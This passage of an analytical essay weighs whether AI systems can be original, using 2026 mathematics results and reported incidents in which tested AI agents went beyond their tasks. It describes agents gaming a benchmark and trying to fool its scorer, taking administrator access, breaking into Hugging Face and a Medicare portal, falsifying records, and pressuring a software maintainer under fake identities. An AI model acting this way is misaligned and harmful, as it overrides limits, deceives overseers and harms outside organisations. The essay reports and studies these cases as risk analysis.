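Mathematics offers a harder test because it has many questions that no person has been able to answer. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He conjectured in 1946 that among n points on a flat sheet, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than n. The model proved that it can grow faster than that. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques led to solutions of other important problems.

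Both the problem and the branch of mathematics were already known, so this could count as a combination of existing ideas. But mathematicians had failed to find the combination for 80 years, and it proved useful well beyond the original problem, a quality Deutsch calls "reach".

In August OpenAI announced ten more results, this time from Astra, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had also tried other major problems without success but had not disclosed how many. The article called for a test with a list of open problems fixed in advance, so that every failure would count.

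Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published such a test a few weeks later. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe 68 conjectures that Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked from 652 open ones. He chose the hardest and most interesting problems, and only those where a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with 72 hours of working time and 300 dollars of computing. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

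Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. None of the models had seen a solution in training, because their training data ends in June at the latest, before anyone had solved any of the problems.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, so a low score on such hard problems doesn't show that they are beyond AI. The release contained 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math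 Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, among the claimed results.

OpenAI published roughly one family of results for every eleven problems the model attempted. This isn't an exact success rate, since a family can contain several results and OpenAI included only those it considered significant.

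### How much has survived checking

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspects there are more errors. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

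Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 manuscripts, or about 22 per cent, had been verified in Lean as of 8 October. A Lean check shows that each step follows from the last, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Even if every unchecked manuscript were worthless and a few of the checked ones answered the wrong question, well over a hundred new theorems would probably remain. Some would be minor, and others may follow from one another, but they would still be enough to refute the idea that these systems can only repeat what they have read.

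However, a correct proof may not explain much. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, an article in The Conversation describes how a senior colleague of its author looked up the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. It was so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. Deutsch made a similar point about chess in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). He said that a human champion can write a book about how he won, but a program that beats him can't, because it doesn't know what it has done. Language models can at least try to write such an explanation. If readers can't understand it, critics have a reason to deny that the model has explained its solution, but not that it has solved the problem.

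### Where the ideas came from

Several of the year's results led to disputes about credit. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that after the August announcement two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in Astra's proofs. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model needed about 88 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. 24tv.ua reports that OpenAI denied this.

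Credit can be hard to divide between a model and the researchers who use it, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose biologists study an unusual enzyme for years and share their notes with a language model, which then works out what the enzyme does. The model may have added an important step, but the biologists had already found the enzyme and learned a good deal about it, so the case would be poor evidence that the model could have made the discovery alone.

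The disputes make it difficult to tell how much a system originated, especially when outsiders can't see what it was given. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families in its October release and, according to International Business Times, did not publish the prompts. The disputes don't prove that the systems copied anything. Human researchers also build on other people's arguments and sometimes forget to credit them.

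People can also help a machine by telling it which problem to try. One of Astra's August results was that nonsofic groups exist, which settled a well-known question in algebra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that two other models have since proved this in ordinary chat windows. He thinks the obstacle to a result is often just asking the right question. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complains that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it. A researcher who picks a promising problem has already done some of the work, because most problems are either too hard to solve or too dull to be worth solving.

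### Research without an answer key

A model that works in Lean can check whether a proof is correct without human help. It can discard thousands of failed attempts, so a person needs to look only at the proofs that pass. Meadows wrote on Deep Dish in 2025 that AI would become extremely good at tasks of this kind, but that almost nothing in real life has such clear conditions for winning. He expected a collection of excellent specialised tools rather than a general intelligence that could tackle any problem.

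Research in other fields often has no equivalent of a proof checker. Suppose someone gives an AI agent the question behind an unpublished study and asks for a finished paper. The agent might write all the code and run every experiment without help, but the researchers who did the study might still reject its paper because the results were dull or unconvincing, which a proof checker could not have detected.

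Critics would expect this from a machine that can carry out instructions but can't judge what its results are worth. Even if the authors accepted the paper, they would have done the most creative part themselves by thinking of the question.

Deutsch considers that part essential. An engineer who wants a better battery knows roughly what success would look like, whereas nobody had asked for a smartphone before someone thought of it. In the TNO interview he said an AGI must be able to answer questions "we didn't even know to ask". He gave the example of a doctor who suspects that a patient has a disease nobody has described and explains how it develops. An AI trained to find known diseases in X-rays can outperform the doctor at that task without ever suspecting a new one.

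The mathematical results don't test this ability, because people supplied the questions. ARC-AGI-3 tests it a little, since players have to work out the goal, but a designer has already set that goal.

### What Deutsch would accept

Deutsch has long distrusted tests of behaviour, because a program's good result may reflect the knowledge of its makers. In the mirror test, for example, an animal has to use its reflection to learn something about itself. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch says that programmers could easily make a computer pass this test, but it would pass because they understood mirrors.

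When the TNO interviewer mentioned that AI had discovered new antibiotics, Deutsch replied that the AI had probably matched the properties of chemicals with those of bacteria, and that this was not really explanatory knowledge. He said programmers can put knowledge into a system without meaning to, for example when they decide which data are relevant.

Deutsch has similar doubts about conversation. Turing proposed that a machine could show it thinks by talking so well that a judge takes it for a person. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch objects that a program which keeps a judge unsure for longer is not necessarily closer to being a person. But he agrees with Turing that we will know an AGI when we see one, so he still thinks behaviour can be evidence.

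In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, got David Deutsch, who wrote *The Beginning of Infinity*, to be more specific about what would count as an AGI. Altman was on stage in Berlin and Deutsch joined by video from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics, and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen this one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes the question in full. Asked whether this would make the model an AGI, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

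Solving quantum gravity would be impressive evidence because no human has the theory, so an AI's makers couldn't have put it into the program, even by accident. The story is included because Deutsch sees human thinking as primarily about choosing motivations, and says we know people are general intelligences by telling their story (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*).

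The October manuscripts partly meet the first requirement, since nobody had the proofs before, but not the second, because OpenAI chose the problems. A model could easily write that it had always wanted to study prime numbers, but that account would be false if it worked on them only because an employee had pasted the problem into a prompt.

A model's account of its own methods may be unreliable. A reader told Deep Dish that Anthropic's language model Claude had solved an arithmetic problem by a strange method of its own, then described the usual method taught in school. Anyone applying Deutsch's test would therefore need records of what the model did as well as its explanation. People also misremember how they got their ideas, but a historian can check their letters and notebooks.

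### Discovery or recombination

Deutsch has named a result that would change his mind, which many critics have not done. Without such a test, critics can reclassify any success as unoriginal. If a machine finds a proof, they can say it recombined known techniques, and if mathematicians call one of the techniques new, they can say it was implicit in the training data. A critic could dismiss any human discovery the same way, since each one also starts from something people already knew.

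In 2025 critics treated the lack of discoveries by AI models as evidence for their view. Meadows thought enthusiasts must be puzzled by "the Dwarkesh question", named after Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why models that have memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. By the same reasoning, any discoveries the models do make must count against the critics' view.

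Suppose a critic was 80 per cent sure of premise 4 in 2025. The critic thought a machine had a 10 per cent chance of making an important mathematical discovery by the end of 2026 if the premise was true, and a 50 per cent chance if it was false. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a discovery would have raised the critic's confidence to (0.8 × 0.9)/(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 88 per cent. A discovery should lower it to (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 44 per cent. A critic who thought a discovery was equally likely in both cases wouldn't need to change their mind, but couldn't have counted the years without one as evidence for the premise.

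Critics could make premise 4 easier to test by saying in advance what would count as more than recombination. Meadows did this with his prediction about an AI trained only on music up to the sixteenth century. Researchers could similarly train a model on nothing written after 1900 and see whether it arrived at relativity or quantum theory. Today's models learn from so much modern writing that nobody can easily tell which parts of a discovery were already in their training data.

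Critics can also defend premise 4 by raising the standard for originality, but this makes premise 2 implausible and premise 1 harder to believe. They can say that a machine has originated something only when it produces a theory as deep as quantum gravity, for a problem it chose itself. No machine has done that, so premise 4 holds for now, but almost no people have done it either. Premise 2 would then imply that a system fails at novel problems unless it can do work like Einstein's, yet the engineers in the imagined attack on the electricity grid found a way to defeat the program without any new physics. Premise 1 would imply that killing everyone requires a discovery of that depth.

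If the standard of originality is low enough to include what those engineers did, AI systems in 2026 seem to meet it at least sometimes. Finding an unexpected link between two branches of mathematics is surely as original as deciding to send crews out to the switches. I can't find one standard at which all four premises look likely.

Critics could still argue that the progress of 2026 came from engineers' new ideas rather than from scale. Premise 4 covers only the same designs with more data and computing power, but companies also keep changing their training methods. OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the model behind the October manuscripts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's ability comes from size. But this defence offers little reassurance about extinction, since the companies intend to keep developing new methods.

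### The originality an attack would need

A conjecture doesn't change while a machine is working on it. In Epoch AI's test, a model has 72 hours to write a proof, check it, find the mistake and try again, and failed drafts do no harm. The model is like the thief who has copied a locked file and can try every code in private. Success under those conditions is weak evidence of how a machine would cope with people who see its first attempt and change their plans.

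ARC-AGI-3 resembles a real conflict more closely in one respect, because it rewards players who learn from few actions. Blind search works poorly when attempts are scarce, and the adapter results suggest that Astra relies on something better. However, the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the guards in the maze don't change what they guard after losing. KataGo also played unfamiliar positions superbly until an opponent searched for positions it misjudged.

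Who chooses the problem also matters a great deal. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems and publish the successes. Similarly, an attacker with 4,000 possible ways into a power company's computers could get in even if only one in eleven worked, or one in a thousand. But when defenders set the problem, the attacker has to solve that one, and a system that can solve only 2 of 68 problems chosen by someone else would probably fail to solve the next one. The 2-in-68 rate can't be used to estimate the chances in a conflict, though, because Bloom chose problems that had defeated professional mathematicians, and few obstacles that defenders could improvise in an afternoon would be nearly as hard.

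Critics most confidently deny that machines can invent the question, but this ability may matter less in a conflict than in science. Someone had to think of the smartphone, whereas a program already has a problem to solve when people cut the data lines that carry its commands to the switches. A system with Astra's skills would probably notice that its commands had stopped working, test what it could still affect and revise its understanding of the situation. To regain control, it would then have to deceive the crews, bribe them or stop them from reaching the substations, and puzzles and proofs don't measure how well it could do that.

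## What happened when AI agents met human opponents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies and a government institute were testing went beyond their tasks and broke into real organisations, or tried to. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, not to hurt anyone, and the people they came up against had not prepared for them. The cases still give some idea of how much such an encounter depends on new ideas and how much on speed, numbers or human error.

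### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

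OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, examine what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found an improvised message board inside a software service they all used, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

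Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the passing answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed that the scoring program would read a record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring program. The company's engineers, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), believe the aim was to steal the solutions.

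OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade, so they could have handed in the answers they already had. Critics can fairly cite this as a case of machines being very good at pursuing an idea and poor at questioning it, since hundreds of agents worked for days from a false explanation. However, the agents did run experiments, in which some risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. A large population has the advantage that it can lose a few members this way and carry on.

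### When people noticed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The table combines OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes a longer report by Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
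|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service that carried their messages | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, took the service offline and blocked the flaws they knew of |
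| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw | OpenAI resumed testing |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Security systems raised signals, but nobody connected them |
| 13–16 July | Took their last recorded action at Hugging Face on 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access and later announced the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Regained administrator control inside OpenAI | OpenAI saw an alert, stopped the tests and realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

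Of these cases, the events of early July come closest to the contest that the novelty argument describes. People put an obstacle in the agents' way, and within about two days of the last repairs the agents got around it using a flaw that nobody had known about. New attackers similarly got past each repair to KataGo, but in July the defenders were people, not a machine.

This was still far from a machine outwitting determined opponents. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access, so the new board was a variation on something that had worked before. The staff who made the repairs were fixing a damaged service. Leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet understand that agents were cooperating, so they had no reason to design obstacles to it.

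### Speed, numbers and ordinary mistakes

Hugging Face's engineers recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took over four and a half days, roughly one every 22 seconds. On Saturday 11 July, the rate was about one every 11 seconds. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands on a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A skilled human team might have found the same route, but would have struggled to try so many possibilities in a weekend.

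Human mistakes made the agents' work much easier. Customers had left passwords exposed on the internet. According to noze, a configuration error had also given one shared account at Hugging Face far more power than it needed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis for security specialists, concludes that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not.

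That is a little too dismissive, because the agents also found several flaws that nobody had reported before. Finding such a flaw takes more than repeating a known attack, though it doesn't require a new theory of how computers work. In the imagined grid attack, the engineers showed originality when they sent out crews, and by that standard these agents were sometimes original too. But their discoveries might have been useless if people hadn't left passwords exposed and ignored alerts. The agents were fast and numerous enough to exploit these mistakes before anyone understood what was happening.

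The defenders did not need original ideas either. Hugging Face cut the attackers' network access, replaced the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July, staff found one more version from the same family and shut it down. These measures could work because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers. An AI that had copied itself onto rented servers, as Karnofsky imagines, would keep running after its developer ended the test.

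Luck may also have helped. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. By that morning, all the agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as central coordinators of the attack had stopped, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

AI tools helped the defenders, as Grace, Barak and Edelman expected. Hugging Face first detected the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. However, safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, but a defender who had not found such a model would have lost time.

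The agents downloaded four private collections of computer code, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets related to tests like the one they were taking. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models on the same kind of cybersecurity challenge across 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

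Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered trying again under a new name.

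For a short time, a person resisted the agent, and the agent changed its behaviour in response. It hid the evidence and returned under a false name. Both are old tricks, so it did not need a new idea to keep going. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. It had not expected deception of this extent and severity, and had never before seen an agent target real people in this way. Although the behaviour was unforeseen, a careful reviewer could still cope with it.

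People won here by following a routine. Software projects check outside contributions because human attackers have been submitting malicious ones for years. The case fits the critics' prediction that people would stop an uncreative machine, but it doesn't support their explanation that people keep inventing obstacles the machine has never met.

AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Repeated attempts could overcome that vigilance. Suppose reviewers reject 99 per cent of malicious contributions, and agents submit them to different projects. The chance that at least one gets through after n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 99.9 per cent for 700. The 99 per cent figure is invented, and reviewers would become more careful once they heard about the campaign. But agents that need only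 one careless reviewer benefit from repeated attempts, just as people do when they need only one successful counter-strategy.

AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour. That quick response is reassuring, but it came three days after the actions began because AISI had no system for watching the test as it happened. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so an agent that knew it was in a real conflict might behave differently.

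Other incidents that summer also began with an error or a lapse in supervision. Braddish reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* that Anthropic mistakenly gave its model internet access and that the model broke into the systems of three outside organisations. When AISI published its findings in August, a second testing organisation disclosed its own cases. Some of the attempts to hack outside systems succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

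### An intrusion that nobody saw

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that after the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government believes the agent did not reach any personal information.

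OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while investigating misbehaviour by its models. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an investigation later that month. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint about the delay and says the investigation will also cover why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts from Canberra, reports further delay on the Australian side.

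Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has published the method, so outsiders can't judge how original it was. It may have been very simple. Nobody was watching, and that decided the outcome. The novelty argument relies on people posing problems that a machine can't solve, but for 54 days nobody knew there was a machine to oppose. The agent's goal was apparently only to get some spending figures. An agent with a harmful goal could have used that time to prepare something worse, though a more active intruder would also have been easier to notice.

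### Two measured contests

Incidents show what can happen but are a poor guide to how often it happens. AISI also runs The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The simulation has no active defenders, so nobody investigates an alarm or locks the agent out. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos completed the attack in six of ten runs in May 2026, up from three in ten in April. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The site says it could not check these figures against AISI's own publication.

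If every step is equally difficult and independent of the others, finishing all 32 steps in 60 per cent of runs requires a success rate of about 98.4 per cent per step, since 0.984³² is about 0.6. Finishing in 30 per cent of runs requires about 96.3 per cent. Improving the success rate on each step by about two percentage points therefore doubles the chance of completing the whole attack.

The same multiplication would help defenders. If they had a 5 per cent chance of catching and expelling the agent at each of the 32 steps, its chance of finishing would fall from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.95³²). The 5 per cent is an illustration, and the events at Hugging Face suggest it could be too high during a weekend when nobody connects the alarms. Still, a simulation without defenders can't show whether an agent would cope with people who respond.

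The report of the same tests mentions a second simulation, Cooling Tower, of an industrial control system. Mythos reportedly completed it in about three of ten runs. This simulation is closer than the first to the imagined attack on the electricity grid, at least until the engineers cut the data lines.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published a study which found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions. Expert debaters should be especially good at adapting their arguments to an audience, so the result counts strongly against the belief that only a true AGI could outdo skilled people at influencing others. It also makes one part of a takeover easier to imagine, since an AI that needed human helpers would have to persuade them.

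But persuading people in a study is different from getting a suspicious person to do something harmful. The maintainer whom AISI's agent approached could inspect the malicious code rather than judge who argued better, and refusing it was the safe choice. People under attack could protect themselves in the same way by insisting on evidence they can check, although an AI might make requests that are hard to check or target people who don't try to check them.

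### Unprepared defenders and limited aims

These cases give opponents of the novelty argument considerable evidence. Systems that critics don't regard as true AGI found previously unknown flaws, organised themselves in the hundreds and deceived people, and their makers foresaw little of it. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

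Critics can reply that the agents achieved little even with the advantage of surprise. Once people knew what they were dealing with, they took control fairly quickly. AISI needed about an hour, and OpenAI stopped its tests on the day it made the connection with Hugging Face. Defenders who expected such an attack could do much better, for example by practising against copies of the same models.

The cases did not test a sustained contest between agents and people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they hid what they did for that purpose. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, but wherever the agents explained their reasons, they were trying to deceive the scoring program, not the people in charge. An agent that wanted to survive would have had reason to hide from those people and to leave OpenAI's computers before they reacted. Prepared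 attackers may also appear before prepared defenders do. OpenAI expects criminals to build groups of agents like these deliberately, and it tells organisations to treat such attacks as a credible near-term threat.

The agents of 2026 were still very far from threatening human extinction. They showed some skill at deception but met none of the other conditions that Vermeer's team at RAND set out. They did not aim to kill anyone, they damaged only computer systems, and they depended completely on machines that people owned and maintained.

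These cases may also make human defenders look more capable than they are, because the public knows only about intrusions that somebody eventually detected. The Medicare portal's operators did not notice theirs, and OpenAI was able to tell them about it only because it had searched through its models' past behaviour.
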